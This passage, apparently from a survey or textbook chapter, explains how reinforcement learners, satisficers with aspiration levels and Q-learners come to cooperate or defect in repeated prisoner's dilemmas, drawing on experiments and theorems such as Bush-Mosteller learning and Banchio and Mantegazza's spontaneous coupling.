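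In these rings each player affects only one other, whereas in a public goods game each affects everyone. In 1976, Powers, Riddle and Phillips tried something closer to a public goods game, with groups of three in which each choice rewarded or punished both of the others. A player could then receive a reward and a punishment at once, and none of the six groups reached ten cooperative rounds in a row. All six new groups did when the experimenters withheld payoffs until the three choices agreed, so that the players were always rewarded or punished together.

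Mitropoulos (2000) criticises the methods of the early studies in *Learning under minimal information*. In some, people could press the buttons whenever they liked and did so hundreds of times in five minutes, while an experimenter wrote down four running totals every 30 seconds. Participants might also have guessed from the timing that another person was responding. Colman and colleagues add that most studies paid people in worthless points, and that experimenters often delivered the payoffs by hand.

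### Why standard reinforcement does not predict cooperation

Mitropoulos first asked what a standard reinforcement model predicts. The model is the urn rule associated with Erev and Roth, with one addition: players may forget some of their past payoffs. Mitropoulos simulated 1,000 pairs for 1,000 rounds at each of several rates of forgetting. Some of the results were:

| Weight kept on past payoffs each round | Pairs ending with both cooperating | Pairs ending with both defecting |
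|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 25% | 18% |
| 1 (no forgetting) | 23% | 16% |

In the remaining pairs, the players ended up choosing different actions, or at least one was still mixing the two. No more than a third of pairs reached mutual cooperation at any rate of forgetting.

This is because the model has a version of win-stay but no lose-shift. A reward adds balls of the colour the player just drew, whether that action helped or hurt the partner. A payoff of 0 adds no balls, and forgetting shrinks both colours in the same proportion, so the player's probabilities do not change after a loss. Two players who have drifted into defecting therefore keep receiving 0 and continue to defect.

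Mitropoulos then ran an experiment in which 17 pairs played 100 rounds, with each player earning 0 or 0.30 Deutsche Mark per round. Participants knew that they had a fixed partner and that a fixed table determined both players' payoffs, but they didn't know the table and never saw their partner's choices or earnings. The average rate of cooperation rose from about 54% to 66%.

This gradual rise did not reflect gradual learning in most pairs. Seven pairs settled on mutual cooperation. Five did so by the ninth round, one began cooperating at round 65 after a chance run of matching choices, and only one moved towards cooperation gradually. The other ten pairs never settled, and their players showed no significant trend.

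In the ten unsuccessful pairs, players usually repeated their last action, 63% of the time after a reward and 58% after no reward. These figures understate how well the win-stay, lose-shift rule describes people in general, because they leave out the pairs in which both players kept winning and staying. Still, the unsuccessful players followed the lose-shift part of the rule less over time, switching after 42% of losses in the first half and 38% in the second.

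Mitropoulos also tested a rule of his own, in which a player remembers the last few payoffs from each action. If only one action has produced nothing but good payoffs in that memory, the player chooses it, and otherwise the player tosses a coin. Pairs who always followed this rule would eventually cooperate permanently, and with a memory of up to three payoffs they would probably do so within 100 rounds. Too few pairs in the experiment managed to cooperate for the rule to describe their behavior well. The reinforcement model fitted individual choices better, but Mitropoulos concludes that neither model fitted particularly well and that people seemed to be searching with more complicated patterns.

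### Pairs learn slowly, larger groups hardly at all

Colman and colleagues tested the predictions about group size with networked computers and real money. In their first experiment, 85 students at the University of Leicester played 200 rounds in ten pairs, five groups of three, five groups of four and five groups of six. Each choice earned 5 pence or nothing. Random delays after each choice hid the computer's wait for other people, and nobody guessed afterwards that others had been involved.

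Cooperation rose in the pairs but not in the larger groups. The table also shows the predictions of a noisy version of the rule, which the researchers fitted to these results:

| Group size | Observed, rounds 1–50 | Observed, rounds 151–200 | Model, rounds 1–50 | Model, rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 67% | 54% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51% |

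Cooperation in groups of six stayed between 55% and 58%, partly because one group cooperated much more than the others. The rise in pairs was not significant in a conventional analysis of variance (p = 0.09) but was significant in a time-series analysis of the average over 200 rounds. With only ten pairs, one or two that settled on cooperation could account for much of the rise. The average correlation between choices within a pair also rose, from 0.12 in the first 50 rounds to 0.42 in the last 50, while choices in different pairs remained unrelated.

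In the noisy version of win-stay, lose-shift, a player initially breaks the rule 20% of the time after a reward and 50% of the time after no reward. Both error rates halve every 200 rounds. With a 50% error rate, the player chooses at random after no reward, so at first the model is closer to "win-stay, lose-randomise".

Errors do more damage in larger groups. If one player in a cooperating pair makes an error and nobody makes another, the pair produces three harmful choices, including the error, before cooperation returns. A group of four produces nine, and a group of eight produces 27. Larger groups also take longer to return to cooperation, so another error is more likely before they do. At the initial error rates, a pair in which one player has just defected has a 10% chance of returning to mutual cooperation without another error. For a group of four, Colman and colleagues put the chance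 at 0.04%.

Errors after rewards are the damaging ones because they break up existing cooperation. If two players tossed a coin to decide whether to switch after every loss but never switched after a win, they would reach lasting cooperation after about seven rounds on average. Larger groups of any size would also reach it eventually, since sooner or later everyone would defect at once, and then all might happen to switch to cooperation together.

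The model explains the effect of group size better than it explains the slow learning in pairs. If the error rates stayed at 20% and 50%, a pair would cooperate about 52% of the time in the long run. At half those rates, it would cooperate about 70% of the time. The simulated improvement therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed decline in errors. In the data, pairs' errors after rewards fell from 29% to 16%, but their errors after losses stayed near 50%. Two identical players with the error rates of the last 50 rounds would cooperate only about 54% of the time, not 67%. One likely reason for the gap is that some pairs cooperated almost all the time while others barely learned, as in Mitropoulos's experiment.

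Telling players about each other did not reliably increase cooperation. In a second experiment, Colman and colleagues told participants that the computers were linked and that other people might affect their payments. The five pairs cooperated 58% of the time in the first 50 of 200 rounds and 60% in the last 50, ending slightly below the uninformed pairs. The groups of three and four showed no sustained learning. The researchers suggest that knowing about the others gave people more false theories to test.

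Discussion helped more in a third experiment, where participants played 50 rounds for 50 pence each and could talk for up to a minute after every ten. After round 30, the experimenter told them that their choices affected one another. Pairs reached 80% cooperation in the last ten rounds. Groups of three rose from 43% to 76% between the fourth and fifth blocks of ten, mainly because two of the five groups suddenly worked out the solution. Groups of four stayed near 50%. A fourth experiment, without discussion, offered groups of three and four £1 for each reward and took away 50 pence for each punishment, but neither group size showed a clear upward trend over 50 rounds.

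## Satisfaction, aspiration levels and lasting cooperation

Win-stay, lose-shift needs a threshold that separates good payoffs from bad ones. Economists call this threshold an aspiration level. They call players satisficers if they look for an action that pays enough, even if another pays more. In richer models, a payoff far above the aspiration level encourages a player more than one just above it, and the aspiration level can change with experience.

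### The Bush-Mosteller model

In 1955, Bush and Mosteller published a model of learning by reward and disappointment. Macy and Flache adapted it to social dilemmas in 2002, and Izquierdo and colleagues later replicated and extended their work.

Each player has a probability of cooperating, an aspiration level A and a learning rate ℓ between 0 and 1. After a round, the player turns its payoff into a stimulus between −1 and 1:

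s = (payoff − A) / (largest distance between A and any of T, R, P and S).

The player then adjusts the probability p of the action it has just taken:

if s is positive, new p = p + (1 − p) × ℓ × s

if s is negative, new p = p + p × ℓ × s.

The other action gets the remaining probability. If every payoff is above A, only the first formula applies and the model is a form of the Cross rule. If every stimulus is 1 or −1 and ℓ is 1, the model is win-stay, lose-shift.

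In the running example with an aspiration of 2, the stimuli are 1 for T, 0.5 for R, −0.5 for P and −1 for S. Suppose two players each cooperate with probability 50% and have a learning rate of 0.5. One round changes their probabilities as follows:

| Outcome | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 for each | 62.5% for each |
| Both defect | −0.5 for each | 62.5% for each |
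| One defects | 1 for the defector, −1 for the cooperator | 25% for each |

Mutual defection disappoints both players, so they become more likely to cooperate. When only one defects, both become more likely to defect, because the defector is pleased and the cooperator is disappointed.

Since T and S are equally far from 2, players who start with equal probabilities of cooperating always have equal probabilities. At this learning rate, their probability of defecting falls by a quarter if they both cooperate or both defect. If they make different choices, their probability of cooperating halves.

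### The resting point at 37%

At any learning rate, matching choices shrink the probability of defecting by a fraction ℓ/2, and different choices shrink the probability of cooperating by a fraction ℓ. The choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)² and differ with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is now each player's probability of cooperating. The expected change in p is

(ℓ/2) × (1 − p) × [p² + (1 − p)²] − ℓ × p × 2p(1 − p),

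which simplifies to

(ℓ/2) × (1 − p) × (1 − 2p − 2p²).

This is zero when p is 1, and also when p² + p = 1/2, so that p = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37. The players become more cooperative on average when p is below 0.37 and less cooperative when it is above. At this resting point each player earns about 1.73 a round, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection but less than the 2 that two players would earn if they chose by tossing a coin.

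Macy and Flache call a point like this a self-correcting equilibrium. In a self-reinforcing equilibrium, each player always chooses the same action and is satisfied with the result, so neither ever changes. The only such state in this example is the one where both players always cooperate. Izquierdo and colleagues tightened the definition of a self-correcting equilibrium because the original also included points from which the players drift away after a small disturbance.

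### How pairs escape

The average movement is misleading at high rates of cooperation. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 90% and ℓ is 0.5. Their probability of cooperating rises to 92.5% if they make the same choice, which happens 82% of the time, and otherwise falls to 45%. On average it falls to 84%, but a rise is much more likely than a fall, and each rise makes another more likely. Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that such a pair has a 44% chance of cooperating in every round from then on.

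From the resting point, the chance that the two players never again make different choices is only about 1 in 55. If their choices do differ, they return to lower rates of cooperation, but they can still reach lasting cooperation from there. In simulations with a learning rate of 0.5, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds.

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, prove a general result of this kind for a large family of rules. Two players eventually cooperate forever if mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both and neither player has an action that always satisfies that player while always disappointing the other. The proof shows that, wherever the players start, they have at least a fixed positive chance of beginning an endless run of cooperation within a few rounds, so with unlimited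 attempts they must eventually succeed. The argument requires satisfaction to raise the probability of an action at a geometric rate, which is also why runs of identical choices can last forever under the Cross rule.

Flache and Macy (2002) call this chance escape "stochastic collusion". They find it in a general model that includes Bush-Mosteller learning and a version of Roth and Erev's rule as special cases. Hopkins and Posch's theorem rules out this outcome for the basic urn rule, but it assumes that every payoff is positive, so no payoff counts as a disappointment.

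Slow learning makes escape far harder. With a learning rate of 1/16, each player's probability of defecting shrinks by only about 3% of its value when both make the same choice, so reaching cooperation takes a very long run of matching choices. The chance that a pair at the resting point never again makes different choices falls to about 2 in 10¹⁵. Pairs can also escape after a few mismatched choices, so the true chance of escape is somewhat higher. Even so, Izquierdo and colleagues found simulated pairs still clustered around the resting point after 2,097,152 rounds.

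The theorem implies that these pairs will eventually cooperate with probability 1, but 37% is the better prediction for any period an observer could wait. Izquierdo and colleagues therefore distinguish the "long run", in which slow learners linger near the resting point, from the "ultralong run", in which they have escaped it.

Izquierdo and colleagues also noticed that some of Macy and Flache's simulations ended at exactly 100% cooperation, even though the formulas bring a probability ever closer to 0 or 1 without reaching it. They suggest that rounding errors in the computer may explain this.

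### Different aspirations and occasional mistakes

An aspiration of 2 works because it lies between P and R, so mutual defection disappoints both players and mutual cooperation satisfies them. Other levels lead to different outcomes in the running example:

| Aspiration of both players | Outcomes that satisfy both | Where play ends without mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | All four | Any of the four |
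| Between 0 and 1 | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection | Either of these |
| Between 1 and 3 | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation |
| Above 3 | None | Both keep mixing |

Players who aspire to a payoff above 3 never settle. At an aspiration of 3.5, for instance, the expected change in their probability of cooperating is zero when both cooperate 43% of the time, and they have no satisfactory state to move to.

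Mistakes weaken cooperation even when aspirations are right. At a learning rate of 0.5 and an aspiration of 2, one accidental defection takes a fully cooperative pair back to a 50% chance of cooperating for each player. If each player makes a mistake in one round out of a thousand, such a mistake occurs about every 500 rounds, and the pair repeatedly loses and regains cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues found that pairs with a learning rate of 0.25 took much longer to recover and so spent more time near the resting point.

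Cooperation is even more vulnerable to mistakes when aspirations are low. With an aspiration of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting probability of 90%, about 70% of pairs end up cooperating and 30% end up defecting if no one makes mistakes. Rare mistakes eventually move nearly all pairs to mutual defection. A player who defects by accident in a cooperative pair earns 4 and becomes much more likely to defect again, while a player who cooperates by accident in a defecting pair earns 0 and has no reason to cooperate again. A pair leaves mutual defection only if both players cooperate by mistake in the same round.

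### How disappointment discourages defection

Bendor and colleagues ask why players who can earn 4 by defecting do not learn to do so. If two cooperators have aspirations just below 3 and one tries defecting, the pair tends to go through the same steps by which win-stay, lose-shift corrects a mistake. The partner is disappointed and becomes more inclined to defect too. Once both defect, both are disappointed and become more inclined to cooperate.

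The defector loses the extra payoff as soon as the partner responds. This pattern resembles a punishment strategy like Grim, but it also leads back to cooperation.

This resemblance makes it hard to infer a rule from behaviour. Izquierdo and colleagues note that many people learn to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, although most reinforcement models that experimenters had used predicted otherwise. Erev and Roth accounted for this cooperation in 2001 by letting simulated players learn which repeated-game strategy to use, including tit-for-tat. These players also learn from payoffs, but they need to see what their partner did.

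In the theory of Bendor and colleagues, satisficers cooperate because each player's change of behaviour alters what the other player experiences. Their cooperation does not come from an inability to find the best action, since in the same model a single player with self-consistent aspirations always reaches the highest possible payoff in an unchanging environment.

### Aspirations that match experience

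A player who has never seen the payoff table cannot know that an aspiration of 2 falls between P and R, so a modeller who fixes it there gives the player information they lack. Bendor and colleagues deal with this by requiring aspirations to be consistent, meaning that each player's aspiration equals the average payoff that learning with that aspiration eventually produces.

Consistency alone excludes very little. If both players always defect and aspire to exactly 1, they get what they expect and never change. Any other fixed pair of actions also persists if each player aspires to exactly the payoff it yields them. Bendor and colleagues therefore add rare "trembles", in which a player forgets its experience and restarts with a randomly chosen strategy. An equilibrium with consistent aspirations is the limit of such processes as trembles become rarer, where aspirations equal average payoffs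 in each process. A weaker version requires aspirations to equal average payoffs only in the limit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation passes the stricter test. Mutual defection passes the weaker one and, under further conditions, the stricter one too. When both players' aspirations are 1, defecting never yields less than they aspire to, and a single tremble can move them from cooperation to defection, while moving back takes two. The theory therefore allows a pair with high aspirations to cooperate and a pair with low aspirations to defect, with each pair's experience confirming its aspirations.

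No other outcome with equal payoffs is possible. If both players aspired to 2, they would eventually cooperate and earn 3, so their aspirations would be too low. Bendor and colleagues could not rule out outcomes in which one player averages more than 3 and the other between 1 and 3.

This result concerns the ultralong run, which makes it hard to apply to slow Bush-Mosteller learners. Two slow learners who both aspire to 5/3 have a resting point at which each cooperates a third of the time and earns 5/3 on average. They could stay there for millions of rounds, and throughout that time their average payoffs would match their aspirations. An aspiration that gradually followed average payoffs would also settle at this value. Consistent aspirations can therefore coexist with modest cooperation for any practical length of time.

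### Aspirations that adapt during play

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, let aspirations change during the game. A player repeats its last action if the payoff met its aspiration. Otherwise it switches with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. Each round's payoff also moves the aspiration, and rare random trembles shift it up or down. They prove that both players cooperate most of the time in the long run if aspirations adapt slowly enough and trembles are rare enough.

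This conclusion is stronger than that of Bendor and colleagues, who found that mutual defection could also last. One difference is that the trembles here affect aspirations. Suppose both players are defecting and aspire to 1, and one player's aspiration jumps to 1.5. That player is now dissatisfied with 1 and may try cooperating. If so, the partner earns 4 and the partner's aspiration begins to rise. If both aspirations are above 1 when the players next defect together, both are dissatisfied and may switch to cooperation in the same round. They then earn 3 each, which satisfies them, and their aspirations climb towards 3.

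A similar jump does less damage at mutual cooperation. A player whose aspiration rises from 3 to 3.2 may defect and earn 4, but this disappoints the partner, and soon both defect. Each still wants much more than the 1 they now earn, so they keep switching until they return to cooperation. A downward jump has no immediate effect, since 3 is still satisfactory.

The speed condition matters during this recovery. If aspirations moved halfway to the latest payoff every round, a defection followed by three rounds of mutual defection would reduce the victim's aspiration from 3 to 1.06 and the defector's to 1.31. The shortfalls would be so small that the players would rarely switch, and they could settle for mutual defection. Slow updating keeps their aspirations close to the payoff from cooperation.

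Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse a simpler version without trembles, which they call the S-algorithm. A satisfied player repeats its action, and a dissatisfied one chooses at random. The aspiration then moves towards the latest payoff:

new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and a high value means slow updating.

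The outcome depends on the players' initial aspirations. Two players who start with aspirations of 0.5 and both defect in the first round earn 1, are satisfied, and defect forever. Two who start at 5 are dissatisfied with every payoff and choose at random, earning about 2 on average. Their aspirations gradually fall towards 2, and once both are below 3, the first round of mutual cooperation satisfies both players and they keep cooperating. Crandall and Goodrich describe earlier work which found that high initial aspirations were also needed in a social dilemma with many players and actions.

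Adapting the aspiration level also protects a player from a partner who never cooperates. With a fixed aspiration of 2, a slow Bush-Mosteller learner facing a constant defector keeps cooperating about 41% of the time, because neither action satisfies it. It earns 0.59 a round and the defector earns 2.24. A player using the S-algorithm lowers its aspiration until a payoff of 1 satisfies it, and then defects permanently.

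### Why the partner has to stay the same

All of these arguments depend on the disappointed player meeting the defector again. In most models of learning in large populations, players meet a new partner each time, and one player's change of strategy hardly affects anyone's average payoff. Bendor and colleagues point out that a defector in such a population can keep its gains, because the player it disappointed reacts in games with other partners.

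Suppose every player in a very large population uses exact win-stay, lose-shift, and 1% of them defect in the first round. With fixed partners, every pair containing a defector is back at mutual cooperation by the third round. If players are instead paired at random every round, each early defector usually meets a cooperator and keeps defecting, while its partner switches to defection. A player defects in the next round exactly when the two choices in its pair differ, so if a proportion d defects in one round, 2d(1 − d) defects in the next. Defection rises from 1% to 2%, then 4%, then 7%, and is close to 50% after eight rounds.

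Cooperation stays near 37%, and players earn 2 each on average. A player who always defected would earn 2.5 in this population, so the learners have not found the best response, but their cooperation has fallen by half. Slow Bush-Mosteller learners with an aspiration of 2 would also hover near 37%. Players can settle at this rate without a fixed partner, but they need one to escape it, because two players who separate immediately cannot build up a lucky run of matching choices.

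Random matching therefore removes the route to full cooperation, but it does not necessarily reduce cooperation to zero. In *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) study a large population in which players get a new partner each round and share an aspiration level that follows a statistic such as the average payoff. The more dissatisfied players are, the more quickly they switch. As the title indicates, cooperation in this model can be partial.

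Cooperation can emerge even when aspirations depend on the whole population, as long as partners remain fixed. Dixon (2000) models an economy of many separate markets in which firms compare their profits with the average across all markets. Under fairly general assumptions, this pushes the firms in each market towards collusion, which is the cooperative outcome for them but not for their customers. Once firms in other markets collude, those in a competitive market earn less than the average, so they keep experimenting, and the same rivals remain to react.

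Changing partners can have the opposite effect on other kinds of learner. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) studies players who gradually adjust their strategies for a whole repeated game in whichever direction raises their own payoff. This typically leads to poor payoffs in stable pairs, but brief encounters in a large population can reverse the direction of learning, and with flexible partner choice it can produce the best possible payoffs. The satisficers here, by contrast, only repeat or abandon an action.

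Large groups weaken the mechanism even if membership is fixed. One defection has less effect on each of the others, so it may not disappoint anyone enough to make them react. If cooperation collapses, everyone has to return to it at about the same time. When each disappointed player switches with probability one half, a defecting pair has a 1 in 4 chance of switching together, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a group of ten. Bendor and colleagues conclude that cooperation is impossible in their model with a continuum of players, where no individual has any noticeable effect.

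They expect the same weakness in pairs whose members give the distant past as much weight as the present. One defection hardly changes a long-run average, so the partner has little reason to respond.

### What inertia contributes

Many theorems about satisficers assume inertia, a tendency to repeat the last action even after a disappointment. Inertia breaks certain cycles. For example, suppose both players in a coordination game are disappointed whenever they choose different actions. If each always switched after a disappointment, they would keep swapping actions and never coordinate. With inertia, one player will eventually repeat its action while the other switches.

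The prisoner's dilemma with an aspiration of 2 has no such trap, because a player who defects against a cooperator is satisfied. Macy and Flache's model lacks inertia in this sense, but its players still end up cooperating.

Inertia slows the move to lasting cooperation. If satisfied players always keep their action and disappointed ones switch with probability k, reaching lasting cooperation from mutual defection takes (3 − 2k)/k² rounds on average. This is 1 round if disappointed players always switch, 8 if they switch half the time and 280 if they switch a tenth of the time.

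Even 280 rounds is short compared with the millions that slow Bush-Mosteller learners can need. A player with inertia may take a while to abandon a bad action, but it keeps cooperating after a single round of mutual cooperation. Each success raises a slow Bush-Mosteller learner's probability of cooperating only slightly, so it can still defect by chance after many successes.

### When a satisficer meets a player who averages payoffs

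The argument about disappointment also requires a partner that responds to it. A player that averages payoffs with Leslie and Collins's correction does not respond, and at a temperature of 0.5 it ends up cooperating 12% of the time whatever the other player does.

Pairing this averager with a satisficer gives the following long-run payoffs per round:

| Satisficer's rule | Averager earns | Satisficer earns | Two such satisficers earn |
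|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Bush-Mosteller, aspiration fixed at 2 | 2.09 | 0.95 | 1.73 each near the resting point, 3 each after escaping |
| S-algorithm, slowly adapting aspiration that starts high | 1.95 | 1.00 | 3 each |

The Bush-Mosteller satisficer cooperates about 40% of the time because mutual defection keeps giving it payoffs below its aspiration level. The averager benefits from this cooperation without learning anything about its partner's rule.

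Adapting aspirations help less here than against a constant defector. When the S-algorithm player defects, it usually earns 1, but it earns 4 whenever the averager explores cooperation. These occasional high payoffs raise its aspiration above 1, so the next payoff of 1 falls short and the player starts choosing at random. Its average payoff then falls to 0.86, which brings its aspiration back below 1, and it returns to defecting. Its aspiration and average payoff therefore both stay close to 1, which implies that it cooperates about 36% of the time against this partner.

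The averager does better than the satisficer in both pairings, but two satisficers would earn 3 each, more than the 1.95 an averager earns against a satisficer. Against an averager, another averager earns 1.24, while a satisficer earns 1. The choice between the two rules is therefore a Stag Hunt, in which satisficing is the better choice only if the other player does it too.

The comparison changes when Bush-Mosteller learners learn slowly. Until a pair of them escapes the resting point, each earns 1.73, and either could earn 2.09 by switching to payoff averaging. The choice between rules is a prisoner's dilemma during this period, which may last longer than the players' entire interaction.

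## When two independent learners drift away from the best response

The averager in the last comparison kept defecting because Leslie and Collins's correction made both of its estimates move at the same speed. Standard Q-learning doesn't include this correction, and two standard Q-learners can cooperate for long periods, although neither has an aspiration level and each usually takes the action with the higher estimated payoff.

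### How a shared history biases the averages

Suppose that over some stretch of play the partner cooperated in a share a of the rounds in which the learner cooperated, and in a share b of the rounds in which the learner defected. The learner's average payoff is then 3a from cooperating and 4b + (1 − b), or 3b + 1, from defecting. Cooperation looks better whenever

a − b > 1/3.

If the partner's behaviour has nothing to do with the learner's, a equals b and defecting looks better by 1, as it should. But a and b can differ even if neither player reacts to the other. Suppose both go through the same two phases, equally long. In one phase each cooperates 90% of the time and in the other 10%, and within a phase they choose independently. The learner's average payoffs are:

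| | From cooperating | From defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative phase | 2.70 | 3.70 |
| Uncooperative phase | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Both phases together | 2.46 | 1.54 |

Defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating within each phase, but cooperating gives a payoff 0.92 higher overall. This happens because nine tenths of the learner's cooperative choices fall in the phase when the partner is also cooperating, and nine tenths of its defections fall in the other phase. Here a is 0.82 and b is 0.18. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

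The same inequality applies when a partner does respond. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) analyses a chain of players who each see only the previous player's move. Cooperating is a best response there if it raises the next player's chance of cooperating by at least the ratio of the payoff a player gives up by cooperating to the benefit it provides. In the running example these are 1 and 3, so the ratio is again 1/3. Spiegler's players gain from cooperating because the next player reacts to it. A learner who cooperates because of the two phases loses 1 in that round, even though its averages look the same as they would if a partner were responding.

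### How two Q-learners fall into step

A Q-learner keeps an estimate for each action and updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. Economists usually combine this with the ε-greedy exploration rule, where ε now stands for the exploration rate. The learner takes the action with the higher estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of the two actions at random with equal probability. When ε is 0.1, it takes the less favoured action in 5% of rounds.

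Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show how two of these learners can create the shared phases by themselves. In the running example, with a step of 0.05, an ε of 0.1 and no weight on future payoffs, a typical cycle goes like this:

1. Both players prefer cooperating, and V(C) is close to 2.85 because the partner cooperates 95% of the time. About once in 20 rounds a player tries defecting and usually receives 4. When V(D) is already near V(C), this raises V(D) by about 0.06.
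2. V(D) eventually overtakes V(C) for one player, who starts to defect. The other now receives 0 for cooperating, so its V(C) drops and it soon defects too.
3. Mutual defection pays only 1, which lowers V(D) by about 0.09 a round. V(C) barely moves, because each player now tries cooperating only once in 20 rounds. It still reflects the time when the partner was cooperating.
4. Within a few rounds V(D) is below V(C) for both players, and they return to cooperation.

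One round of mutual defection undoes roughly what the players learned about the advantage of defecting from 30 rounds of occasional experiments. Neither learns how low the payoff is for cooperating with a defector, because both tend to stop defecting at about the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The players keep no record of what the other did, so the brief spells of mutual defection are not punishment, though an observer might mistake them for it.

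To analyse the process, Banchio and Mantegazza let the steps shrink towards zero, so that the estimates follow their average movement, and assume that both players begin with identical estimates. They study a family of prisoner's dilemmas in which the benefit of cooperating can be any multiple of its cost above 1. Coupled learning has a resting point if

ε < 1 − √(cost/benefit),

which is 42% in the running example.

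The two-phase calculation explains this threshold. At the resting point, the two estimates are equal and a − b is exactly 1/3. The largest possible value of a − b is (1 − ε)², which occurs when both players prefer cooperating half the time and defecting the other half, always together. So a − b can reach 1/3 only if (1 − ε)² is at least 1/3, which means ε can be at most about 42%. With an ε of 0.1, Banchio and Mantegazza's formula implies that the players prefer cooperating 97% of the time. Allowing for exploration, they cooperate in 92% of rounds and earn about 2.85 each, compared with 1.10 if both had settled on defecting.

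Mutual defection is also a resting point, and the players' starting estimates determine which of the two they approach. If both begin with low estimates for cooperating, they defect and never receive enough evidence to change. High starting estimates favour cooperation, much as high initial aspirations do for satisficers.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) find the same threshold in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. In a one-shot dilemma, where players do not condition on earlier rounds, mutual defection is the only resting point at which each learner strictly prefers a best response. At the cooperative resting point, the learners are indifferent between the two actions. Learners with sufficiently optimistic starting estimates approach this point, and their cooperation rate there tends to 100% as exploration becomes rarer. Because defecting remains the better action throughout,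 Geng and colleagues attribute this cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates.

Simulations with ordinary step sizes show similar cycles. Banchio and Mantegazza ran pairs of learners for 100,000 rounds with a step of 0.05, an ε of 0.1, a weight of 0.9 on the next round and starting estimates above any achievable value. Where the benefit of cooperating was small relative to its cost, the players learned to defect. Elsewhere they switched unpredictably between the two actions and cooperated most of the time. In *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game*, Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues (2017) say that earlier researchers had found it hard to get Q-learners of this kind to cooperate at all, and they identify conditions on the payoffs and learning parameters that help.

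### How the pattern breaks down

Coupling depends on the players changing direction together, but in practice they explore in different rounds, so their estimates drift apart. Suppose one player starts defecting several rounds before the other. Each of those rounds lowers the cooperator's V(C) by 5%. The two then enter mutual defection with different estimates and may leave it at different times. Whoever returns to cooperating first receives 0, which lowers that player's V(C) too. The players often synchronize again. But if one player's V(C) drops below about 1, that player values even mutual defection above cooperating, and its partner soon stops cooperating too.

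Mutual defection is much harder to leave than to enter. A player who tries cooperating receives 0, which lowers V(C) further, while the partner receives 4, which makes defecting look even better to the partner. The asymmetry is similar to the one under Young's trial-and-error rule, under which a single experiment could end mutual cooperation but not mutual defection.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove this for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. They keep the step fixed and let exploration become rarer without ever stopping. A chain of single experiments leads from every other resting state to mutual defection, and a single experiment cannot dislodge the players from the most stable form of mutual defection. In the limit, the players spend all their time in that most stable form. If exploration stops altogether, however, they can remain at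 mutual cooperation forever.

Xu and Zhao also tested Banchio and Mantegazza's theory by simulation, in the same family of games. Their results look like this when restated in terms of the benefit and cost of cooperating:

| Change | Predicted effect on cooperation | Result in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| ε cut from 0.1 to 0.00001 | More cooperation, in more games | Less cooperation where the benefit is up to 4 times the cost, and hardly any below that ratio |
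| Weight on the next round cut from 0.99 to 0.01 | None | Much less cooperation where the benefit is up to 4 times the cost |
| Step cut from 0.05 to 0.005, with ε at 0.00001 | Closer agreement with the theory | Cooperation only where the benefit is at least about 9 times the cost |

In the running example, the benefit is 3 times the cost. At that ratio, these simulations suggest that learners who explore very rarely will defect, although the theory predicts almost full cooperation. The two analyses take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza shrink the step at a given exploration rate, while Xu and Zhao shrink the exploration rate at a given step. Real learners have steps and exploration rates above zero, so the simulations are the better guide to their behavior. The simulations also show that Banchio and Mantegazza's close match between theory and simulation came partly from their choice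 of parameters.

An observer may never see the return to defection, though. Xu and Zhao's simulations with an ε of 0.00001 and a step of 0.05 last a billion rounds. Pairs with a step of 0.005 eventually defect even where the benefit is about 14 times the cost, so that a defector gains only 7% over mutual cooperation. But the time this takes rises steeply as the gain from defecting shrinks. Xu and Zhao compare the process to a random walk in which some experiments move the players towards defection and others move them away. The expected time grows roughly in proportion to the distance if moves towards defection dominate, and exponentially if moves away from it dominate.

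*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) seems to leave more room for cooperation than Xu and Zhao's theorem. It also studies players who gradually stop experimenting after exploring enough, and finds that a formula relating the learning rate to the payoffs determines whether they learn to cooperate or to defect. The analysis extends to players with different rules for experimenting, which may reconcile the two papers. Xu and Zhao's theorem covers rules such as ε-greedy, which try an action equally often however bad it looks. Under a logit rule, a player rarely tries an action that looks much worse and often tries one that looks almost as good. Counting experiments then can't show which outcome lasts, because some experiments are far less likely than others.

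### Exploration rules and steps that restore defection

The simplest remedy is more exploration. When ε is above 42% in the running example, coupled learning no longer has a resting point and the players learn to prefer defecting. They still cooperate at least 21% of the time because they toss a coin to choose their action when they explore. Where the benefit of cooperating is 9 times the cost, the threshold rises to 67%, far more exploration than researchers normally use.

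Making the two estimates move at equal speeds prevents the drift at any exploration rate. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner with this property learns its dominant action whatever rules the other players follow, as long as everyone keeps exploring. When both players start defecting, V(C) falls as fast as V(D), so they are not drawn back to cooperation. Leslie and Collins's correction equalises the speeds on average and needs only the player's own payoffs. With an ε of 0.1, it multiplies the step for the less favoured action by 20. A base step of 0.05 then becomes 1, so each experiment with that action completely replaces its old estimate.

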